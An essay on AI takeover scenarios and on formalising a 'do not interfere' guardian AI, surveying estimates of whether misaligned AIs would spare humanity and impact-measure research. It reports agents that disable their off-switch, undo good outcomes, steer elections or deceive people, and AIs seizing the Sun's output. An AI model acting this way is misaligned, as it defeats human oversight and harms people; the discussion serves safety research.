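Drescher works through a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors within 31 years. The first mirrors power further mining, so the work speeds up. For 27 years, people on Earth would notice almost no change in the sunlight. It would fall by a few per cent in the following year and reach roughly zero by the end of the 31 years. Earth's surface would freeze within months, and the oceans would freeze over centuries.

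The AI could leave a gap in its swarm of solar collectors so that sunlight still reaches Earth. Drescher suggests that collectors could steer out of the way whenever they were about to block that light. This would reduce the swarm's area by about 5 parts in ten billion, but the collectors would need engines. A permanently empty band along the plane of Earth's orbit would need no engines but would reduce the area by about 4 parts in 100,000.

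These figures are too low because they treat the Sun as a single point. Seen from Earth, the Sun is a disc about half a degree wide. To keep the whole disc in view, a gap at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to be roughly 860,000 kilometres across. A moving gap of that size would take up about 14 parts in a million of the swarm, and a fixed band of the same width would take up about 0.7 per cent. Extra collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth. The AI would have to build more, but its energy loss could still be close to 4.5 parts in ten billion.

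The gap would also need upkeep. Collectors would break down and drift across it, slowly darkening Earth unless something kept clearing them away. An AI that included the gap in its original design but later stopped maintaining it could let Earth freeze.

However, an AI that spared Earth might lose more from delay than from forgone sunlight. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, so even its entire output is trivial over the long run, but during any delay the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that preserving Earth as well would probably reduce the AI's long-run resources by less than a billionth.

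The AI could keep people alive with fewer resources than it would take to leave them the Earth. It could boil the oceans and house everyone in shelters, or copy their minds into computers using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore save them and use their planet for something else.

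### Would an AI pay for it?

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Similarly, an AI that cared nothing for people would gain a little by taking Earth's sunlight and lose nothing that it valued.

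Yudkowsky doubts that people could buy the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both will go on existing. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Likewise, what people could sell to an AI might be worth less than the sunlight they need to survive.

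He also doubts that AIs would be content with a few solar panels. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

Readers pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. One added that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. These are fair criticisms of the example, but Yudkowsky's point is narrower. Arnault can easily afford to spend $77, but he will only spend it on something he wants. Similarly, the size of the solar system does not make an AI want to keep people alive.

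In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives another reason an indifferent AI might attack. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second, and Soares thinks destroying them would be easier than watching them. Carl Shulman replied that the AI would have the resources to assign several superintelligent police officers to every human. The reserve would then have a guardian whose main job was to protect the AI from people.

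In the same exchange, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that even slight concern for humans matters because sparing them would take so few of an AI's resources. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes they barely care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI's preferences might be just as messy, so it would be hard to be confident that it had no concern at all for the civilisation that made it.

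Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, mostly because AIs might fight each other, kill people to win power or have other plans for Earth.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But people who want to preserve a wilderness might also change it, for instance to reduce animal suffering. Similarly, an AI that cared about humanity might replace it with an improved imitation. Soares gave a low probability to a future close to the strictest kind of reserve, in which people survive but remain confined to the solar system with primitive technology.

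Christiano seems right that confident predictions of extinction are hard to defend when sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources. But slight concern for humans would produce a reserve only if the AI cared about actual people, living on the actual Earth and making their own decisions. Each of these requirements rules out some way of satisfying a vague fondness for humans with fewer resources. The AI would also have to care enough to give those resources up. As one of Yudkowsky's readers observed, an AI could prefer a world with more happy humans, all else being equal, and still have a stronger preference for using their atoms for something else.

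Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimates humanity's chances if misaligned AIs seize power. He puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or too busy competing with each other, or they might never act on the motive. This leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and works (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After adding other dangers, including deaths in the takeover itself, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

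A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* predicts either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let AI industry kill them by accident. All of these numbers are guesses, and the gap between 85 and 15 per cent reflects how little anyone knows.

### What would people in the reserve lose?

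Nesov expects humanity to survive but be permanently disempowered, with AIs keeping almost all the resources and people never able to get them back. He calls this likely if AI development continues on its current path and the resulting AIs care at least slightly about human welfare. Daily life could be very good. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to mistreat people for profit, as farmers do with animals.

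If the estimates of the resources needed are roughly right, an AI willing to devote anywhere from a billionth to a thousandth of its resources to people could keep them alive without giving them any real power. That millionfold range would make this balance sturdier than one reader thought. The reader called it fragile because AIs that valued humanity a little less would let it die out, and AIs that valued it a little more would share power.

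The loss is clearest for people who want to change. Nesov points out that one star system has only so much matter, so people confined there could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, their small share of energy would also run out sooner, limiting how long they and their civilisation could last. Nesov concludes that humanity would do better to pause AI development, even for 1,000 years, than to give away nearly everything within ten.

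Earth is not a permanent refuge either, because the Sun is slowly growing brighter and will eventually make the planet too hot for life. The philosopher Karim Jebari and Anders Sandberg argue that industrial civilisation is the biosphere's best hope of lasting longer, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Humanity*. If the people in a reserve gave up advanced technology, or the AI forbade it, they would need the AI to save them from the Sun and would go extinct if it strictly refused to interfere.

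Many people, though, might lose very little from confinement. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children, enjoying parties and visiting sacred places, from exotic ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. People can satisfy nearly all their mundane values near Earth, while satisfying exotic values requires distant galaxies. If the space near Earth were used for mundane values and distant galaxies for exotic ones, both kinds might be 99 per cent satisfied. The post puts the likelihood of something like this outcome at about 5 per cent.

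The post also admits that there is something troubling about using almost all the stars for one set of values and calling the division fair. People might want more after thinking harder about their values, or after meeting minds from beyond the boundary. It proposes firewalls to stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones. These would help people on Earth stay content, but partly by keeping them from learning what they were missing.

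How much humanity loses also depends on what the AI does with the rest of the universe. Under the Earth-cosmos binary, people choose the division, and the rest fills with something of great moral value. An AI with no such instructions might keep the same reserve, where people could live identical lives, but fill the rest with something worthless.

Saving resources would not by itself justify confining people to Earth. By giving up one part in four billion of the reachable universe, an AI could give humanity the whole Milky Way, with at least 100 billion stars and room for people who wanted to leave Earth or become something else. It might still refuse, because people with that much space and energy would be much better able to build a rival.

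## Can "do not interfere" be defined precisely?

A reserve and a protectorate both depend on an AI that can distinguish leaving people alone from interfering with them. A human official could rely on common sense, but a guardian's designers would have to define restraint in terms the AI can calculate. For about a decade, researchers have worked on a modest version of this problem, which is how to get a robot to do a job without causing damage that nobody thought to forbid.

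*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that carries a box across a room. Its designers want it to go round a vase in its path, but they cannot list every object in every room. The paper therefore seeks a general penalty for changing the world, which would protect the vase without the designers having to list it.

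### A reward minus a penalty

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI, called the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, fit most of the proposals into one formula:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, R_spec is the reward that the designers specified for the task, and bₜ is the baseline state against which they measure the agent's interference. The deviation of sₜ from bₜ is d, and λ is the weight given to it. A formula like this is an impact measure, because it penalises an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. Suppose a task earns 10 points and causes a deviation of 4. If λ is 1, the agent nets 6 points and goes ahead, but if λ is 3, it would lose 2 points, so it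 does nothing.

For a guardian, R_spec would reward the prevention of catastrophes, and the penalty would have to do all the work of non-interference. Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when somebody switched the agent on.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had behaved as it really did until its latest step, and then done nothing.

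If a guardian starts work in 2040, its starting-state baseline in 2060 is still the world of 2040. Its inaction baseline is the world as it would be in 2060 if the guardian had never acted, and its stepwise baseline is the same world if the guardian had skipped only its most recent act.

### Measuring the deviation

A simple way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead looked at how many other states the agent had put out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

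reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and N is the number of steps that it takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number no larger than 1 that makes slow routes count for less. Relative reachability is then

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(reach(bₜ, s) − reach(sₜ, s), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. Because of the maximum with 0, states that have become easier to reach add nothing to the sum. If a world has four states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and the agent makes two of them permanently unreachable, the deviation is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

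Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used goals rather than states in *Conservative Agency*. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue but must stay able to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under goal i by taking action a in state s and doing its best from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

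Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing, and some action would change these values to 6 and 9. The penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 5 = 15. At the researchers' default weight of 0.67, if the action earns 1 point, it nets 1 − 0.67 × 8/15, or about 0.64. Turner and colleagues deliberately count gains in ability as much as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this.

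Both formulas measure what the agent can do, which is a serious drawback for a guardian. If a guardian dissolved a parliament but could restore it the next morning, relative reachability would register almost no deviation, even if the members could never restore it themselves. A more powerful guardian can undo more of what it does, so it would receive a smaller penalty for the same act.

### Results from the grid worlds

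Researchers tested these ideas in grid worlds, simple computer games where an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. In one, called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have changed the world from its starting state.

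In Vase, the belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and the standard form of relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact.

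Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five worlds. Each run lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point, and causing a side effect took 2 points off a score hidden from the agent. The agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The first three rows of the table show Krakovna and colleagues' results for relative reachability, and the last five show Turner and colleagues' results for attainable utility preservation.

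| World | What the agent should do | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave the person's food alone | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase | Rescue a vase and leave it safe | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Box | Avoid pushing a box into a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Options | Avoid pushing a crate into a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Avoid bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |
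| Correction | Leave its off-switch working | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Offset | Rescue a vase and leave it safe | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Let a pallet reach a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |

The stepwise baseline passed every test, and Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough to make an agent careful, even though none of the goals mentioned side effects. But the agent that passed all five tests planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that had to learn by trial and error disabled its off-switch. The starting-state result for Correction is also uncertain, because Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test and found that agents with that baseline left the switch alone. They also noted that exact relative reachability requires too much computation for anything more complex than a grid world.

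### Stopping people and undoing good

The two failures in the table that matter most for a guardian are interference, where the agent stops people from changing things (as in Sushi), and offsetting, where it undoes the good effects of its own task (as in Vase). A guardian with the inaction baseline might stop an engineered pandemic, collect its reward and then release the virus, because the survival of everyone it had saved would count as a deviation from the baseline.

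Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a formal definition of interference. Suppose the designers remove the reward for the task, so that the agent earns only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. Let W_π(s₀) be the total that policy π would then earn from the start, and let π′ be a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an incentive to interfere if there is any policy π for which

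W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the default. By this standard, a guardian should have no reason to act when no catastrophe threatens. This is about as close as anyone has come to defining "otherwise do not interfere" mathematically.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, meets this standard in worlds without chance events, provided that somebody supplies the default policy. When the values were calculated exactly, the agent took the sushi every time without a default policy, since a future task might involve it, and never took it with one. When a neural network estimated the values instead, adding the default policy reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run.

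The definition has a loophole when the task is as broad as a guardian's. Almost any political quarrel slightly raises the chance of war, so a guardian could treat settling the quarrel as part of its task, and the formula would not count this as interference.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna also withdrew her earlier support for the stepwise baseline, because it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent delayed harm from its own actions. Suppose an agent goes out shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one where the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, so the agent closes the door.

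Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is welcome. Lindner and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both, while the inaction baseline permits both. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

An example shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a forest covers 100 square kilometres when the guardian starts work, and some villagers are now about to clear 80 of them. The guardian has no other task in the area, so it does whatever keeps the forest closest to the baseline. Before this, it may have done nothing there, stopped a plague that would have killed all the villagers, or built a road to deliver medicine elsewhere, without which nobody could have reached the trees. The table shows how much forest there is under each baseline and what the guardian would do.

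| Baseline | It had done nothing | It had stopped the plague | It had built the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 km²: stops the clearing | 100 km²: stops the clearing | 100 km²: stops the clearing |
| Inaction | 20 km²: allows it | 100 km²: stops the clearing | 100 km²: stops the clearing |
| Stepwise | 20 km²: allows it | 20 km²: allows it | 20 km²: allows it |

With a baseline of 100 square kilometres, the deviation is 80 if the villagers go ahead and 0 if the guardian stops them. With a baseline of 20, these numbers swap.

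The starting-state baseline would have the guardian keep the planet as it was, even stopping people who wanted to plant more trees. The inaction baseline would prevent the villagers from using their own land, because without the guardian they would be dead. That seems absurd in the plague case, but in the road case many people would want the guardian to undo the effects of its own actions, at least by closing the road. The two cases differ in who did what and who was entitled to do it, but their numbers are identical, so no formula based only on the amount of forest can tell them apart.

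A discussion of *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* makes the broader complaint that penalising every departure from a world in which the agent does nothing "basically locks us into a particular world-history". People who responded to the guardian's presence by founding new parties, moving house or having more children would all be departing from that history.

### Small acts with large effects

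Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a more ambitious aim than safe robots. They wanted a superintelligence to be harmless even with a crude goal, such as making paperclips. Their AI would maximise

U = u − μR

where u is the goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ is its weight. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not.

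"Do not interfere" is hard to define because every act eventually changes everything, if only through the weather. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think making the breakfast should count as low impact, since many other small things could have swung the result.

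They therefore compared probabilities instead of actual histories. The designers would pick billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v is one possible combination of values for all of these facts, the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination:

R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

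Suppose the winner of the election is the only fact on the list. If Alice has a 50 per cent chance of winning with or without the AI, the penalty is zero, even if the breakfast turns out to decide the result. But a superintelligence might foresee the effect of the apricots. If it served them knowing that this gave Alice a 99 per cent chance, the penalty would be 0.49. The better an AI can predict, the fewer of its acts count as small. Lindner and colleagues made a similar point about impact measures in general. They warned against solving the problem by making the AI worse at prediction, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them. The problem would be worst for a guardian, which would foresee more than anyone and act where the stakes are highest.

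Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep their AI in a sealed box, mainly so that nobody could see whether it was on, because news that the AI had done anything might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. A guardian that deters wars by making its existence known to everyone could never have a low impact in this sense.

The asteroid test case shows how low impact conflicts with prevention. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, because saving the world has a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs. Alice calculates the horizontal aim and Bob the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so each AI can give its half of the answer and still count its own impact as low. The two answers together let the laser hit the asteroid. This method fails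 if the AIs can observe their surroundings and notice each other, and a guardian AI would need to observe its surroundings to do its job.

Setting the weight μ is also dangerous. Designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no range of μ in which the AI is both useful and safe, so a single small reduction could take it from idle to dangerous.

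### Contracts, labels and rankings

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly shifted from superintelligence to AI agents that people already use to write code or handle accounts. It deals more directly with who chooses the baseline and which changes should count, but it does not supply the missing baseline.

One answer is to penalise harm instead of change. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it chooses a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action as its outcome minus a weighted harm rate, which is measured against a reference action. In medicine, this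 could count against surgery that leaves some early-stage patients worse off than a milder treatment would.

Harm needs a definition too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual definitions, under which a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, from causal definitions, under which the decision must actually cause the harm. A guardian that counted harms would respond more sensibly to the villagers clearing their forest than one that counted trees. But it would have to judge whether the clearing was bad for them, and people wanted a rule of non-interference partly so that the guardian would not make such judgements.

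An agent or its owner could also choose whichever baseline makes its behaviour look mildest. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks that AI agents take, fixes the do-nothing baseline in a contract, so the operator cannot pick a more convenient one after seeing the charge. The founders of a protectorate could write down the guardian's baseline in the same way. But while an insurer can take a customer to court, nobody could enforce a contract against a guardian stronger than every court.

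Practical systems also use labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a widely used standard that lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, although the labels are only advisory. By this standard, a guardian that only watched people would count as read-only and therefore harmless. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) questions whether reading is harmless, using a test in which reading a piece of information can permanently prevent the agent from making a change it needs to make. The test is artificial, but constant watching could affect a society in a similar way, since people who know a guardian is reading their letters may never write some of them.

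*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Preventing catastrophe would be a guardian's task, so it would come last. With a nuclear war hours away, such an AI would wait for permission and then prefer the least disruptive action, however many people died. The low-impact goal also assumes that the world stays the same if the AI does nothing. This is reasonable in the one-round game that Nayebi starts with, but in a society where people are always changing things, the AI would count their changes as its own impact. The agent in Sushi took someone's dinner because it made the same mistake.

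*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for adjusting the weight automatically. It makes an agent more cautious after each bad outcome and less cautious after good ones, so it suits mistakes that people survive.

### Boundaries instead of baselines

Some researchers hope to define non-interference by boundaries around people and groups, because we can see that a boundary has been crossed, as when a burglar enters a house, without working out what would have happened otherwise. A guardian would neither cross these boundaries nor let others cross them.

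The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed this idea in the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, which moves from game theory to AI alignment and existential risk. The boundaries are those of living systems, such as a cell, a person or a country. According to a summary on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), Critch regards them as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. Bargaining theory also needs a baseline, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Boundaries could help supply one if each side keeps whatever lies within its own boundary.

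Critch later defined the idea mathematically in terms of information flow. Roughly, a person's boundary is intact if the outside world affects the inside only through the proper openings, such as the eyes and ears. A bullet or a forced brain implant would violate this condition. The computer scientist David Dalrymple has proposed a related design, in which an AI may carry out a plan only if there is a proof, within a mathematical model of the world, that the plan meets certain safety conditions. Respect for boundaries could be one of those conditions.

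Boundaries suit a guardian better than an impact measure does in some ways. The villagers could clear their forest if it lay within their boundary, whatever the guardian had done before. The guardian could also stop an invasion without working out how history would otherwise have gone, because an army that crosses a border has plainly violated a boundary.

A rule against violating people's boundaries would still let a superintelligence talk them into almost anything, because speech enters normally, through the ears. If the rule also excluded persuasion, the guardian could hardly warn a government that its planned attack would fail. The guardian would also have to cross some boundaries to protect others. For example, it would have to look inside private laboratories to find a group with an engineered virus. It would therefore need a ranking of boundaries, or a threshold for crossing them.

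Somebody also has to draw the boundaries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree deeply about whether boundaries reflect the structure of the world or only the way our minds organise it. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, Ulrich (2022) observes that where people set the boundaries of a research project serves some parties better than others. That choice would matter much more under a guardian. In the tyranny, a boundary around the country would protect the dictator from foreign armies, while boundaries around each citizen would require the guardian to free the prisoners. If parents refuse treatment for their child, the guardian's decision would depend on whether the boundary surrounds the family or the child. The forest may lie within several boundaries if a town downstream depends on it to prevent floods.

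Boundaries also change when people marry, divorce, sell land or secede from countries. If the guardian updated the boundaries each time, it would become the judge of every property dispute and independence movement on Earth. If it never updated them, it would lock in the ones it started with.

### After decades of guardianship

Impact measures are easiest to apply on the day the guardian starts running, when all three baselines are the same. The baselines diverge after that, and after sixty years perhaps none of them will be usable.

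The starting-state baseline would be a world that most living people had never seen and few would want to return to. The stepwise baseline would be what happens if the guardian stops work now. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for an AI driving a car on a motorway, because the car will crash. Stopping would be similarly dangerous for a society that had dismantled its armies and closed its disease laboratories because it trusted the guardian to handle military threats and disease. The guardian could truthfully report that people would suffer terribly without it, even though its presence had made them dependent.

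The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the guardian had never acted. Of the possible baselines, it comes closest to showing people whether they are living as they would have if left alone. But nobody would have any record of that world. It might have destroyed itself in the twelfth year, in which case everything people had done since would count as a deviation, or it might have made a lasting peace that the guardian's arrival prevented. Even if only one event a year could have gone either of two ways, there would be 2⁶⁰ possible histories after sixty years, or about a billion billion.

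Armstrong and Levinstein's method only requires the guardian to estimate how likely each kind of outcome was, not to pick one of these histories. But those estimates have to come from evidence, and the evidence about unguarded societies would be sixty years old, so it would not show how such a society handles the technologies invented since. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if an AI is asked about a hypothetical situation that contradicts its training data, any probability could appear valid. A guardian estimating what people would have done without it might be in nearly that position. Two honest guardians with the same records could describe quite different unguarded worlds, and no observation could show which was right.

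The founders could leave one region unguarded for comparison, as a doctor leaves some patients in a trial untreated. But the people there would know that a guardian protected everyone around them, so they would live differently from an unguarded humanity. If they made a dangerous virus, the guardian would have to end the experiment or let the virus spread.

A different baseline would not depend on the lost history. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that compares an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. A guardian could use this standard by asking what people would decide now if it left every choice to them. After sixty years, though, nearly all of them would have grown up under the guardian and learned from living with it how much danger is normal and which decisions are theirs.

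## Do people run their own lives under a guardian that seldom acts?

Even if engineers found a satisfactory baseline and built a guardian that acted once in fifty years, people could doubt that they ran their own lives. A superintelligence that foresees what will happen if it does nothing, and then does nothing, has arguably chosen the result. An AI that could overrule anybody at any moment also has power over everybody, even if it never uses it. These worries are separate, because a guardian with poor foresight could still have overwhelming force, and one with little force could steer events by choosing when to speak.

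### A gift of $250

Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that to live by your own strength, you must be able to steer your own future and foresee, at least roughly, the results of what you do. Human helpers also steer your future, but clumsily enough to leave you plenty to do, while a superintelligent helper might leave you nothing to do.

In his example, an extremely powerful AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It studies your mind and circumstances and forecasts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself. It hands you $250 and leaves, and you earn the rest as forecast.

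You could say that you made 99.975 per cent of the money, because if you had stopped working after the gift, you would have had only $250. But you could also say that your work made no difference, because if you had been going to slack off, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million.

An outcome depends counterfactually on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Whether your million depends on your work is unclear because there are two ways to imagine you not working. We can hold the gift at $250 and change only what you do afterwards, or we can let the forecast and the gift change too. Yudkowsky connects this to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a sealed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave another containing $1,000. People who take only the sealed box reason as if the prediction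 varies with their decision, so they should also let the gift vary with your work.

The table shows your final wealth under three policies, assuming that the AI forecasts your earnings correctly.

| You would earn | AI always gives $250 | AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
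| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If an AI gives you a fixed $1,000,000, every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. If it instead tops up your earnings to $1,000,000, earning more makes no difference until you pass that amount. The fixed gift therefore interferes less with your life, in this sense, than a top-up of even $250.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI might have given you the flat million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. Its behaviour would look the same to you, but your work would again make no difference. It seems strange for the value of a gift to depend on the giver's private calculations, but Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes care how they get something. Someone who wants to make their own way in life cares whether their own work got them there, whereas someone who wants a cure for cancer doesn't mind who finds it.

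One reader's simpler answer was that what matters is how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be in proportion to the difference in your actions. These suggestions help with guardians because inspectors might be able to test how an AI responds to different choices even if they cannot follow its reasoning.

A guardian with a catastrophe threshold works like Yudkowsky's AI that tops up your wealth, but with a much lower floor. The top-up AI gives nothing to someone who would earn three million dollars, so that person's wealth depends entirely on their own work. Similarly, if a guardian prevents only disasters expected to kill more than two million people, choices with less at stake keep their full effect, good or bad. The top-up AI looks so intrusive because its floor is just above what you would have earned anyway.

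So a guardian does not control an outcome merely by foreseeing it and doing nothing. Suppose two guardians each watch an election, forecast that Alice will win, and do nothing. The first would also have done nothing if Bob had been ahead. The second wanted Alice to win and would have leaked an embarrassing letter to stop Bob. Voters chose their leader under the first guardian, but under the second they could not have elected anyone but Alice. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969, using a similar example, that people can be responsible for what they do even if somebody stood ready to make them do it. If he is right, voters under the second guardian are still responsible for their votes, even though they do not govern their country.

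Neutrality is harder once the guardian has to act. Suppose it can prevent a nuclear war by disabling either side's missiles first, and it foresees that the government that loses its missiles first will fall within a year. Whichever side it starts with, it will affect who governs. If several methods would work equally well, it could choose among them at random, so that at least its own preferences would not decide.

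Yudkowsky also worries that if help is too reliable, people will stop making an effort, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A government that was sure the guardian would prevent any nuclear war might threaten one more freely. The guardian could pretend that it would not help, and a superintelligence might lie well enough to be believed. But people want to actually steer their lives, and under a hidden Protector God they would only believe that they do.

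### Rules that do not adapt to individuals

Yudkowsky's solution is the stable, simple background rules described earlier, which he defends by comparing them with law. He used to think courts followed precedent out of reverence for the past, but later learned that the usual reason is predictability, which lets people sign contracts and make plans knowing how the law will apply. He also observes that people pray to gods but not to gravity. They know gravity makes no exceptions for their aeroplanes, so they learn how it works and build wings.

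Rules like this would solve the problem of the $250. If missiles failed to leave their silos no matter who owned them, governments would plan around that fact, and the results would still depend on what they did. Nobody would gain by flattering the guardian. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that precedent also gives judges a reason to make a good rule instead of favouring the more likeable party, because they know the ruling will bind later courts. A guardian bound by its own precedents would have the same reason to think beyond the case in front of it.

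However, another reader doubted that the rules people want could be as simple as physics. The rules would refer to complicated human matters, so applying them might take intelligence, and people would be living under an alien mind that only looked like a law of nature. A guardian's main rule has this problem, because a biologist cannot work out whether an experiment exceeds two million expected deaths, even though anyone can understand "missiles do not launch". A reply in the same discussion noted that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, because they think in similar ways. That would not help people predict a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems already fail his standard, since nobody can know all the regulations.

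Unlike gravity, a guardian would also have opponents. If it published its threshold for acting, an attacker would know how much harm it would tolerate and could divide a plan into parts that each fell below the limit. To stop this, the guardian would have to judge intentions and consider separate acts together, which would make its rule less like gravity and more like police work.

Somebody must also choose the rules. A superintelligence asked to choose them would foresee, at least roughly, what kind of history each set would lead to. Stable rules do not remove that influence, but they confine it to one occasion, which people could debate and vote on.

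### Doing, allowing and a God who does not intervene

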